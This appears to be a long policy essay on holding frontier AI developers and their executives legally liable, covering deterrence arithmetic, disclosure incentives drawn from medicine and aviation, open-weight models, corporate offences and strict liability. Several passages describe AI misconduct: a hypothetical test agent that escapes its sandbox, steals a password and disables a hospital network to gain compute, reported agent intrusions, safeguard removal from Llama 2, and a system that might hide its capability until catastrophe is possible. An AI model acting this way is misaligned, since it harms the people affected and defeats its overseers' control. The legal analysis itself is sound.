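This problem arises only in the most extreme cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers could survive $20 billion in damages, most of which insurers might be able to cover. A company worth $1 trillion would lose 2% of its value if it paid the full amount. That would hurt, but the company could probably pay, so its owners would have good reason to prevent such a disaster. A smaller developer might not survive the same damages.

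The calculation also leaves out some reasons developers have to be careful. Shareholders usually own other companies, which a $10 trillion disaster would damage too, and executives do not want to kill people. On the other hand, most of a developer's value rests on guesses about future profits, so it would fall quickly after a catastrophe, leaving far less than $1 trillion for the victims.

### An executive's expected sentence

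Prison seems to solve the problem because a bankrupt company's executives can still go to jail. But the threat may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a chief executive can release the model now, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or spend a month on improvements that would cut it to 0.5%. If a catastrophe happens, there is a 10% chance that prosecutors can prove both gross negligence and causation. The sentence would be 20 years. If she releases now, her expected sentence is:

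0.01 × 0.10 × 20 years = 0.02 years, or about 7 days

The month's delay would reduce this by less than four days. A purely calculating executive would launch early if doing so could add $100 million to the value of her shares.

In theory, doubling the sentence to 40 years would add another week to the expected prison time, but a 60-year-old executive might not live to serve the extra years. Because her lifespan limits her time in prison, her punishment may be the same whether she kills a thousand people or a million, much as the owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $2 trillion or $10 trillion.

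Expected values can understate how much people fear prison. Her chance of going to prison is 1 in 1,000, and many people would pay a lot to avoid even that. Tsetis's sleepless nights suggest he was one of them. However, punishment that comes only after a catastrophe has other weaknesses as a deterrent.

Executives who release a dangerous model usually think it is safe. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a million will see almost no chance of being punished for one. Stockton Rush had a stronger reason to be careful than any prosecutor could have given him, because he was going to be inside the *Titan* submersible himself, and he still dived. The threat of prosecution would also start with no record of convictions to make it credible, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no functioning court to hold the trial.

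The numbers look different if the law punishes the skipped precaution itself. Suppose releasing a model without a required test carries three months in prison, and regulators catch and convict half of those who do it:

0.50 × 0.25 years = 0.125 years, or about 46 days

This is more than six times the expected sentence for the catastrophe, although the maximum penalty is one-eightieth as long. The executive also cannot dismiss it by telling herself the model is safe, because she knows whether the test took place.

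### The drunk driver

The economist Dean Baker makes a blunter case for prosecution in The National Memo's *If Tech Bro Sam Altman 'Drives Drunk,' Let Him Face Criminal Prosecution*. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute its makers, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. He focuses on disasters he considers far more likely than human extinction, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights or falsifying the results of a drug trial. He compares AI companies that test without appropriate safeguards to drunk drivers, who know they are making an accident much more likely. He thinks those who go ahead for the money should be prepared for prison.

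The comparison with drunk driving is a good reply to the excuse that nobody meant any harm, since drunk drivers rarely do either, but it is less useful as a guide to what the law should say. Drunk driving has a measurable limit, and the police can test a driver at the roadside in a few minutes. There is no such test for whether a developer's safeguards were "appropriate". Getting home in one's own car is also a poor reason to endanger strangers, whereas a new model may have large benefits that a court would have to weigh.

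Baker mostly describes what should happen after an AI disaster, but the drink-driving law he uses as an analogy applies before anyone gets hurt. An offence of skipping a required test would work the same way. Legislators who followed his analogy would send inspectors to look for skipped tests instead of waiting for a disaster.

Even prosecutions after the event might do more to deter the smaller disasters Baker describes than to deter a trillion-dollar catastrophe. *The Big Whine*, published in The National Memo, predicts that these disasters would bankrupt the company responsible and might expose its executives to criminal liability. If they happened every few years, executives would see what became of their competitors.

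Les Leopold similarly writes in Common Dreams that one serious prosecution could change the industry's incentives "almost overnight". He suggests that executives would install many more safeguards if they faced charges whenever their systems committed a cyberattack. That policy might have this effect, but it would also mean charging executives who had taken every reasonable precaution. It would serve deterrence better than desert, and it might even weaken deterrence, because an executive who expects punishment however careful she is has less reason to be careful.

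### What the studies found

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Nearly all of the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of getting caught, not what happened afterwards. This suggests that inspectors at AI companies would deter more carelessness than longer sentences.

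Lewis gives a reason not to apply this kind of finding too mechanically. Criminals may regard avoiding capture as a game of skill that they expect to win. A pure game of chance might frighten them more, even with the same odds. An AI executive's situation involves both skill and chance. She cannot fully control whether a model causes a disaster, but she may trust her engineers to prevent one and her lawyers to get her acquitted. If so, she will underestimate both risks.

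Drunk driving provides some evidence that heavier punishment can also work. Benjamin Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests were just above the legal limit with drivers just below it. The two groups were almost equally drunk, but those above the limit faced much harsher penalties and were less likely to be caught driving drunk again. However, these drivers had already been caught once, and a law against AI catastrophes has to deter executives from a first offense.

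Research on deterring companies is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues (2014), found no reliable effect from punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, had more consistent results. The underlying studies varied widely in their methods and in the offences they covered, so the review does not prove that punishment is useless, but it makes it hard to believe that a new criminal offence would achieve much without a regulator to inspect the companies.

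Two other studies come closer to isolating the effect of what executives personally stand to lose. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Simpson gave business students short stories about managers who broke the law for their companies, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Students who strongly disapproved of the crime paid little attention to what they stood to gain or lose. Those with weaker objections were less willing to commit it if they expected punishment. But the students were only imagining what they would do, and the crimes were deliberate. A person cannot weigh the penalty for a danger she has not noticed, so the threat of punishment can only make her look harder for dangers in general.

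In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied executives who ran banks in nineteenth-century New England. Under the old law, a banker's creditors could take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the property of women who married after a certain date. Bankers who married after that date therefore had less family wealth at risk if their banks got into trouble.

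The banks run by these less exposed men borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest for bankers whose wives had brought the most wealth into the marriage.

This is good evidence that personal exposure can make executives more careful, but nobody in the study was at risk of prison. Bankers could also easily imagine a bank failure because such failures were familiar, whereas no AI catastrophe has ever happened. The study fits Tsetis's proposal at least as well if the penalties are civil. Many AI executives already keep much of their wealth in their company's shares and would lose it if the company collapsed. We do not know how much more careful the threat of prison would make them.

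## What personal liability might cost: disclosure, talent and open research

Suppose employees at a frontier developer create 100 dangerous flaws a year and report 90 of them, which the company then fixes. Ten flaws remain. The threat of prosecution might make the employees more careful, so that they create only 80. But if it also frightens them into reporting only 70% of those, 24 flaws remain:

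80 × (1 − 0.7) = 24

In this example, the law does more harm than good unless employees still report at least 87.5% of the flaws. Critics of personal liability worry that it will discourage employees from reporting flaws. They also expect it to drive away careful staff, help foreign competitors and discourage researchers from publishing their models.

### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's warning that civil liability discourages developers from investigating new risks also applies to disclosing them. A company can use records of its tests for a danger to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can use the same records to help prove that the model could cause the harm and that managers knew. In the United States, proof that they knew can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

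Makers of toxic chemicals face the same temptation not to study their products, but regulators often force them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable pressure on AI developers, and finds this especially worrying because the public relies on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands.

Criminal liability could make the temptation stronger for individuals. Insurance can cover damages a manager owes, but not a prison sentence. Under *Rose*, an English defendant may also benefit from having skipped a test.

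Ramakrishnan also describes what economists call gambling for resurrection. A company that has caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, so it may rush out another risky product, hoping to earn enough to survive. An executive who expects prison for an accident that nobody has traced to her company might take a similar gamble, such as leaving a dangerous model running because shutting it down would attract attention.

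Developers sometimes disclose incidents despite these incentives. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from OpenAI's own report, and Anthropic disclosed three earlier intrusions after searching its old test runs. Both companies could already expect civil claims, but their staff had little to fear from the criminal law on hacking, which requires intent. If grossly negligent testing had been a crime, a lawyer might well have told the managers involved to say nothing.

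### Doctors after the Bawa-Garba case

Medicine has more experience with prosecutions for mistakes at work. In February 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, had not recognised how ill he was. She was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed his test results. In November 2015, a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a two-year suspended sentence.

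A medical tribunal later suspended her for a year. Her regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018. She won her appeal that August and was restored to the register, but remained suspended.

British doctors write "reflections", short accounts of what they have learned from their work, including their mistakes. Many believed that Bawa-Garba's reflections had helped to convict her. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), a review led by the surgeon Sir Norman Williams, reports that, according to her medical defence organisation, the jury never saw her reflective statement. Prosecutors told the review that they could use such notes but were unlikely to, yet some doctors had stopped writing them.

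The risk of prosecution was very small. The review counted 47 health professionals prosecuted for gross negligence manslaughter since 1994, of whom 23 were convicted and four later won their appeals. But people decide whether to write something down based on the risk they perceive, so even rare prosecutions could deter many of them.

Surveys at the time seem to show that it did. In an April 2018 online survey by Pulse Today, a news site for general practitioners, 351 of 682 respondents said they had stopped or changed their reflections because of the case. The BMA (2018), the doctors' trade union, found that three-quarters of doctors were cautious about recording reflections.

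These numbers may exaggerate the effect, since angry doctors were probably more likely to answer, and a "cautious" doctor may still have written an honest account. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the BMA's survey, 49% of doctors said they practised defensively, whereas an earlier BMA submission (2018) quoted a survey in which 84% said fear of litigation made them more defensive.

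Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, had better evidence, partly because they happened to be surveying doctors already when the court struck Dr Bawa-Garba off the medical register. They continued until after her successful appeal. Of their 474 respondents, those who answered while she was off the register rated the fairness of the GMC's disciplinary procedures about 1.1 points lower on a seven-point scale than earlier respondents. Confidence later recovered, though not completely. Doctors' intention to write reflections and raise concerns did not change.

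This is reassuring, but the study measured intentions instead of behaviour, only 71 doctors answered after the appeal, and the GMC funded the research. A bigger problem is that the survey began in September 2017, almost two years after the conviction, so it shows how doctors reacted when a regulator tried to end a colleague's career. If the criminal case had already made doctors less open, the first group's answers would already reflect that, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

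*I feel many of my reflections are forced* (2024) found that many trainee general practitioners who had qualified abroad still worried about the legal consequences of their written reflections. Many also tailored these reflections to meet compulsory targets. An AI law that required every engineer to write regular safety reflections might produce a lot of similarly useless paperwork.

### A nurse who reported her mistake

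In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, was supposed to give 75-year-old Charlene Murphey a sedative but gave her a drug that stopped her breathing. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error*, Vaught told her manager immediately, and the hospital dismissed her early the next year. Later in 2018 an anonymous whistleblower alerted a federal agency, which investigated. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. She lost her licence and received three years' probation.

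The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught* objected to "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Nurses told Fortune (2022) that their colleagues would be much less likely to report errors and near misses. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) reports the same prediction from eight nurses at one American hospital. It also reports that some nurses had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors, even when waiting for a written order delayed treatment.

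Eight interviews are too few to show how common this was, and the researchers did not count error reports before and after the verdict. The nurses were also upset that the hospital had dismissed Vaught and failed to support her, which immunity from prosecution would not have prevented.

Vaught was open about her mistake from the start. The hospital knew about it for months but did not report it to the state as the law required. The authorities found out from the whistleblower, so Vaught's prosecution did not simply follow from her confession. A law that punished concealment would have applied to the hospital rather than Vaught.

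In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm. Criminally negligent homicide in Tennessee requires a gross departure from ordinary care, so a law like Kentucky's might not have protected Vaught.

### The scientists of L'Aquila

An earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and six days earlier an official committee had met in the city to assess the danger. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

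The prosecution argued that the seven had assessed the danger superficially and made residents feel safe, so that some stayed indoors after a tremor instead of following the local custom of going outside. Before the meeting the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, which was scientifically unsound.

In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The same distinction seems sensible for AI. An evaluator who honestly reports a 1% chance of disaster has done her job even if the disaster happens, but a manager who tells hospitals that an untested model is harmless can't use that defence.

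But the first verdict had done damage by then. The day after it, the head of the national risk committee resigned in protest, saying its members could not work under such conditions. In January 2013 the authorities advised people in part of Tuscany to spend the night outdoors in case of a strong earthquake, and none came. Critics blamed the verdict for the false alarm. The advice may have been a reasonable precaution, but fear of prosecution can make people warn too much. If it led an evaluator to call every AI model dangerous, executives would soon ignore the evaluator.

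### Just culture in aviation

Aviation regulators try to encourage people to report mistakes without letting serious misconduct go unpunished. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others in aviation, and removed names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA's role also helps because it does not regulate pilots, so they do not have to confess to the agency that could punish them.

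This approach is called **just culture**, which a 2014 European Union regulation defines as not punishing front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The Williams review recommended something similar in medicine, with prosecution only for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". Neither standard would stop a prosecutor from charging a grossly negligent AI executive.

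In 2001 Denmark allowed air traffic controllers to report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to about 980 in the first year of the new system. However, the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the promise of protection. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, to between 40 and 50, which suggests that most of the new reports concerned smaller problems.

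However the exception for gross negligence is defined, an engineer deciding whether to report her mistake has to guess whether a prosecutor will call it gross. She has the most reason to hide her worst mistakes, which are the ones her company most needs to know about.

### Protecting the report

Lawmakers could make safety reports completely inadmissible in court. The Williams review rejected this for doctors' reflections because no other profession has such a privilege and it would make doctors seem above the law. A manager at an AI company could keep proof of her own recklessness out of court by putting it in a safety report.

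A narrower rule would stop prosecutors from using the report, or anything they found because of it, against the engineer who wrote it. They could still use evidence they obtained independently. American constitutional law already requires this kind of immunity when the government forces someone to incriminate herself. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so the law could make them preserve their logs and send them to the regulator routinely. Prosecutors could then rely on the logs without having to show that they would have found them even if the engineer had not filed a report.

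Whistleblower laws mainly protect jobs. California's frontier AI law, for example, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. It does not protect an engineer from prosecution for her part in causing it, so she would need the narrower immunity as well.

The law could also make it riskier to stay silent about a problem than to disclose it. Under an American car-safety law passed in 2000, someone who misleads the regulator about a defect that causes death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years. A person who did not know that the false report would lead to such harm can avoid this penalty by correcting it within a reasonable time. A similar rule would give AI developers a reason to correct false reports.

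Ramakrishnan suggests using personal liability to encourage developers to look for dangers. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not regularly employed credible independent evaluators, its officers and directors would have to pay compensation themselves. He also suggests extra damages for companies that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause. He doubts that such changes would be enough without outside oversight.

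Suppose an engineer forgets to close a test environment's internet connection, and finds the next morning that agents have used it to enter a bank's computers. If she has no protection, prosecutors could use her report as a confession. The narrower immunity would let her report what happened and help the bank without giving prosecutors a case against her. If she deletes the logs instead, she commits a serious crime. If she reports the problem and her manager lets the test continue, the manager is the one at risk of prosecution.

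### Will careful people leave?

People who take danger seriously may also worry most about being blamed for it. If they left safety jobs first, less careful people would replace them, and the threat of punishment would make their companies worse at safety.

KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* gives anecdotal evidence that fear of prosecution can drive people out of nursing. One nurse practitioner in Oregon wondered if she could be prosecuted like Vaught, but she had already spent two years feeling overwhelmed and undertrained during the pandemic. It is hard to know how many nurses would have stayed if the jury had acquitted Vaught.

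Evidence about civil liability suggests people may complain about it more than they avoid it. Texas limited some damages against doctors in 2003, after campaigners claimed that lawsuits were driving doctors out of the state. *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (Hyman et al., 2015) found no sign that the supply of doctors had suffered before the change or grew faster because of it.

British banking also gives little support to predictions of an exodus, since most firms reported no trouble filling senior jobs under the Senior Managers Regime. But prosecutors do not seem to have charged anyone with causing a bank to fail, so senior bankers may not take the threat of prison seriously. An AI law that regularly sent people to prison could have a much larger effect on hiring.

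Personal liability would probably drive away safety staff more than anyone else, since they earn less than chief executives and have less power to prevent a disaster. A law could reduce that risk by punishing the people who make the final decisions and protecting evaluators who give honest warnings. Giving safety staff the legal power to stop a dangerous test might even attract careful people to the job.

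People may also misunderstand what the law punishes. An early version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics warned that founders could go to prison for failing to predict how others would misuse their models. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime, but legislators removed the penalty anyway. Prosecutors might prevent some of this fear by publishing examples of what is not a crime.

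### Insurance, relocation and China

Companies could soften personal liability by paying their executives' legal costs and fines. Directors' insurance usually covers legal costs unless a court finds that the person acted deliberately or dishonestly. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an executive's criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe that her conduct was unlawful. An executive who was careless but honest might qualify. British rules stop financial firms from paying fines that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on their staff, and an AI law could place the same limit on AI companies.

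Some work could also move to places with weaker rules. When California demanded a permit for Uber's self-driving test cars in December 2016, Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of them killed Elaine Herzberg there. A state could still regulate the models sold to its residents, but it may lose control over how developers test them, because tests are easier to move than customers. A federal law would stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving to another state, but they could still run their riskiest tests abroad unless the law covered those too.

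The political argument in Washington is mostly about China. At the Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026, several Republicans worried that new rules would let China overtake the United States. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* made a similar argument against two of Hawley's earlier bills, saying that developers would spend time and money on precautions when they could use both to keep their lead. Those bills concerned product liability and government approval, not punishing individuals, and the article did not estimate how much they would delay developers.

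A developer that released three major models a year and had to run a two-week test on each would lose at most six weeks a year, and less if it ran the tests during other work. Making an executive personally liable for skipping a test would add no further delay unless she became nervous enough to order months of unnecessary checks. That could happen if the law were vague about how much testing was enough.

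Chinese executives can also face personal punishment when their companies cause a disaster. After explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, Chinese courts sentenced 49 officials, company staff and others, and gave the warehouse company's chairman a suspended death sentence. China might not punish AI developers in the same way, particularly if the government considered their work strategically important.

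The worry about China is a more convincing argument against a long pause or a slow licensing system than against prosecuting someone for hiding a failed test. Letting executives hide failed tests seems unlikely to help a country win a technological race.

### Who is responsible for an open model?

A law that names a responsible person works best when one company controls the model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws. A hobbyist retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and uploads the new version to a hosting site. A stranger downloads it and uses it to shut down a hospital. Several people might be criminally responsible:

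| Person | Decision they controlled | When it might be grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's release manager | Publishing the original weights | Tests showed that anyone could easily turn the model into a dangerous weapon, or she skipped those tests |
| Hobbyist | Removing the safeguards and sharing the result | He knew, or it was obvious, that the model could cause serious harm |
| Manager at the hosting site | Keeping the modified model available | She ignored a specific and credible warning |

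The attacker is guilty of the attack whether or not the other three are liable. His free choice may also break the chain of causation, so an endangerment offence would fit their conduct better than manslaughter.

A manager who releases an open model should not be able to blame a hobbyist for modifying it if the change was easy to foresee. In 2023, for example, researchers removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. But it would be unfair to hold the manager responsible for abilities that someone else later added with a large and expensive training run.

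Regulators could use computing power to decide when a modified model becomes somebody else's responsibility. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the person who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Retraining all of its 405 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, which could be enough to remove its safeguards, would take only:

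6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19

That is about 1/500,000 of the threshold. The threshold sensibly keeps the rules for large developers from applying to people who make small changes, but it is useless for identifying someone who makes a model dangerous. Criminal liability should therefore depend on what the person changed and what they knew.

Liability could also encourage developers who worry about being sued to publish their models' weights, even though this is riskier. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it, whereas victims of an attack with an open model may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law reduces the incentive to publish because a developer could also be liable for publishing without a good reason. The incentive could be stronger in a criminal case, where causation must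 be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

### Small developers and safe harbours

A five-person start-up cannot appoint separate heads of evaluations, security and research. The revenue threshold in California's frontier law exempts start-ups, but it could also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model. A better rule would exempt small developers from the paperwork but still make it an offence for them to knowingly or grossly negligently release something that could kill people, which few of them would come close to doing.

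Small developers might also benefit from a **safe harbour**, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that frontier developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models.

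Ball's proposal covers civil claims, but a similar safe harbour could protect individuals from prosecution. The difficult case is one where a developer earns its certificate in March and learns in April that its model can help someone make a nerve agent. If the safe harbour still applied, the release manager could ignore the warning without risking prosecution. It should protect her for relying on the certificate only until she has good reason to doubt it. The conditions also need to be affordable, or large companies would be protected while small ones faced the full risk.

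Independent safety researchers need a safe harbour of their own, because they sometimes have to make a model misbehave to show that it can. American computer security has a partial precedent. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for security research done in good faith. But a later administration could withdraw this policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors, so researchers would be safer with a defence written into the law.

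### Choosing whom to prosecute

A prosecutor could use a gross negligence law against executives who had offended the government, or spare those who had supported it. A vague offence increases this danger, because almost any release of a frontier model involves some risk that a prosecutor could call unreasonable. In most American states, voters elect the attorney general, who may see a famous technology executive as an attractive target.

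The current civil cases show how hard it is to judge a prosecutor's motives. A Republican attorney general in Florida and a Democratic one in California have both sued OpenAI, so loyalty to one party cannot explain both cases. Still, either might have chosen OpenAI partly because ChatGPT is so well known.

American courts rarely stop a prosecution for being selective. A defendant must show that prosecutors spared other people in a similar position and chose her for an improper reason, such as her race, religion or political views. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), she needs some evidence that they spared similar people before she can see the prosecutors' files. An AI executive could struggle to find anyone in a similar position, because there are few frontier developers and their models differ.

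Licensing boards and regulators can also treat people unfairly. The Williams review heard that ethnic minority professionals were over-represented in both criminal and regulatory investigations, though it could not establish why. It found no misuse of the GMC's power to appeal against its own tribunal's decisions, but recommended removing that power because doctors had lost trust in the regulator. A board that wanted to ruin an AI engineer's career could do so without convincing a jury, and usually on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires.

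This is a good reply to someone who wants to replace prosecutors with a licensing board to keep politics out, but it does not show that a new criminal offence would be harmless. The offence would give a government that controlled both prosecutors and the board a second way to threaten a company, and it would add the threat of prison, which a board cannot impose.

Requiring two bodies to agree before a prosecution could offer some protection. In Britain, anyone other than the regulators or a government minister needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to prosecute a senior manager for causing a bank to fail. An AI law could bar prosecutors from bringing charges until an independent technical body had found a serious breach of a published rule. The body could also publish its reasons when it found no serious breach, and prosecutors could publish theirs when they declined to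 charge someone. It would then be easier to see whether one company's executives had escaped prosecution for conduct that led to charges against a competitor's executives.

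## Punishing or suing the company instead

An engineer has less reason to hide a mistake if the law can punish only her employer. Prosecutors would not need to find one guilty person among hundreds. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would also have reason to supervise its managers and dismiss the careless ones. If company liability could do all this, threatening individuals with prison might be unnecessary.

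Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased hacking agent on its internal network. On Monday a monitoring tool reports that the agent has scanned machines outside its sandbox, and the test manager lets the run continue. On Thursday the agent uses a stolen password to enter a hospital group's network and disables the network while trying to free up computing power for its task. Two patients die because doctors cannot see their records, and the hospital group loses $80 million.

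### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new corporate crime. The prosecution would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

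This is a failure-to-prevent offence, a crime that a company commits when someone acting for it does wrong, unless the company proves it had reasonable safeguards. Britain has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. Slabe's proposal is modelled on the newest of these, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which came into force in September 2025.

| | Section 199 | Slabe's offence |
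|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A person associated with the company, such as an employee | An AI system that the company developed and deployed |
| What the prosecution must prove | That person committed fraud, intending to benefit the company | The system caused harm above the threshold |
| Companies covered | Large organisations | Any that developed and deployed the system |
| What the company can prove in its defence | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

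Slabe's biggest change is to remove the need for an underlying crime. Under section 199, someone has already committed fraud, and prosecutors can charge that person even if the company has a good defence. In the hospital case there may be no such person. If the company required every test to stop after an alert, trained its staff to follow that rule and checked that they did, it might well avoid conviction when one manager ignored it. The manager might still be liable for manslaughter because patients died, but if the hospital had lost only money, nobody would be guilty. Slabe's offence would therefore work better alongside personal liability than in place of it.

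Slabe describes his proposal as a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed because the company has the evidence. That reversal is easier to justify for a company, which keeps the records and cannot go to prison. It would probably be allowed in the United States too, since in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence. But the proposal's standard is ordinary carelessness, so a company could be convicted of a crime for a lapse that now leads only to damages.

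In Slabe's view, a prosecution would put the company's safeguards on trial in public. British experience suggests that large companies would usually settle first. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million to suspend a prosecution on charges that included failure to prevent bribery, and two years later the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone. Skansen, a small refurbishment firm, was the first company to contest the bribery offence before a jury, and it lost in 2018. By then it had no business or assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

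Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants companies to change their habits. He points out that American law already punishes some compliance failures directly. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It paid about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the size of its American retail business. A similar cap on an AI developer's computing power might hurt the company more than a fine.

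### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes changing the rule for attributing crimes to companies. An AI system's conduct would count as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Prosecutors could then charge the developer in the hospital case with existing crimes such as hacking.

Slabe considers this elegant but has three criticisms.

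His first objection, which he also makes to the existing *respondeat superior* rule, is that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt. A defender could reply that American judges can reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, and that prosecutors consider such programmes before charging anyone. These practices can make the punishment lighter, but a careful company could still be convicted.

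Slabe's second criticism is that an AI system has no state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a possible answer from Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already infer intention from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They would consider five factors:

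- how far the system went beyond what a human told it to do
- whether it pursued a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was used, including whether the setting was high-risk

The hospital agent scores highly on most of these factors. Under the first, its conduct would look more intentional the further it departed from its instructions. But in a criminal case, the jury could then infer less from that conduct about the company's own fault. This matters less for civil liability, which is Gervais and Nay's concern.

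According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Rhode Island's S0358 would presume that an AI system had whatever mental state a civil claim required, unless the developer showed otherwise. A criminal court could not easily use such a presumption, because the Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that presumed a defendant's intent in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979).

The third criticism is that prosecutors would have to fit an AI system's behaviour into a crime written for people, whereas Slabe's offence requires only harm and a connection to the company. Slabe's offence has the advantage when the harm is large, but existing crimes may work better when it is small. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion might fall below Slabe's threshold, but hacking can be a crime even if it does little damage.

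The requirement of benefit could also make prosecution harder, because the developer gained nothing from shutting down a hospital. Prosecutors would have to argue that the agent was trying to do well on the company's test, and that this was enough of a benefit.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that courts should treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The hospital and the patients' families would then have to prove only that the agent caused their losses.

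Weil's reason is that courts usually consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that followed every standard practice would probably win a negligence case, even if its engineers knew those practices were inadequate. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether to run the test at all.

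Slabe is sympathetic to this for civil claims but warns that punishing careful developers could deter useful work. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This is convincing for products whose price reflects their benefits, but less so for a free model that helps millions of people, because the developer would pay for all the harm and receive only a small part of the benefit.

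Even under strict liability, a company can't pay in full for a disaster whose damages exceed its assets. Weil would therefore require liability insurance. If a smaller accident revealed a risk of uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk as well as compensation for the accident.

Suppose there are 1,000 accidents like the hospital's for every catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Each should then carry punitive damages of:

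$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

A company worth $1 trillion could pay this. If there were only ten such accidents per catastrophe, the company would owe $1 trillion for each, which would bankrupt it. Weil therefore accepts that his proposal works only if these warning accidents are common. A capable system that waited until it could cause a catastrophe might cause no such accidents beforehand.

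Lesser incidents seem fairly common. Dickinson Wright mentions a May 2026 attack on the software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. But no AI catastrophe has happened, so a court could only guess at the ratio of lesser incidents to catastrophes.

American courts would also resist awards of this size. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The $10 billion in the hospital case is 125 times the group's loss. A legislature could instead require the company to pay the money to the state as a penalty, but the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

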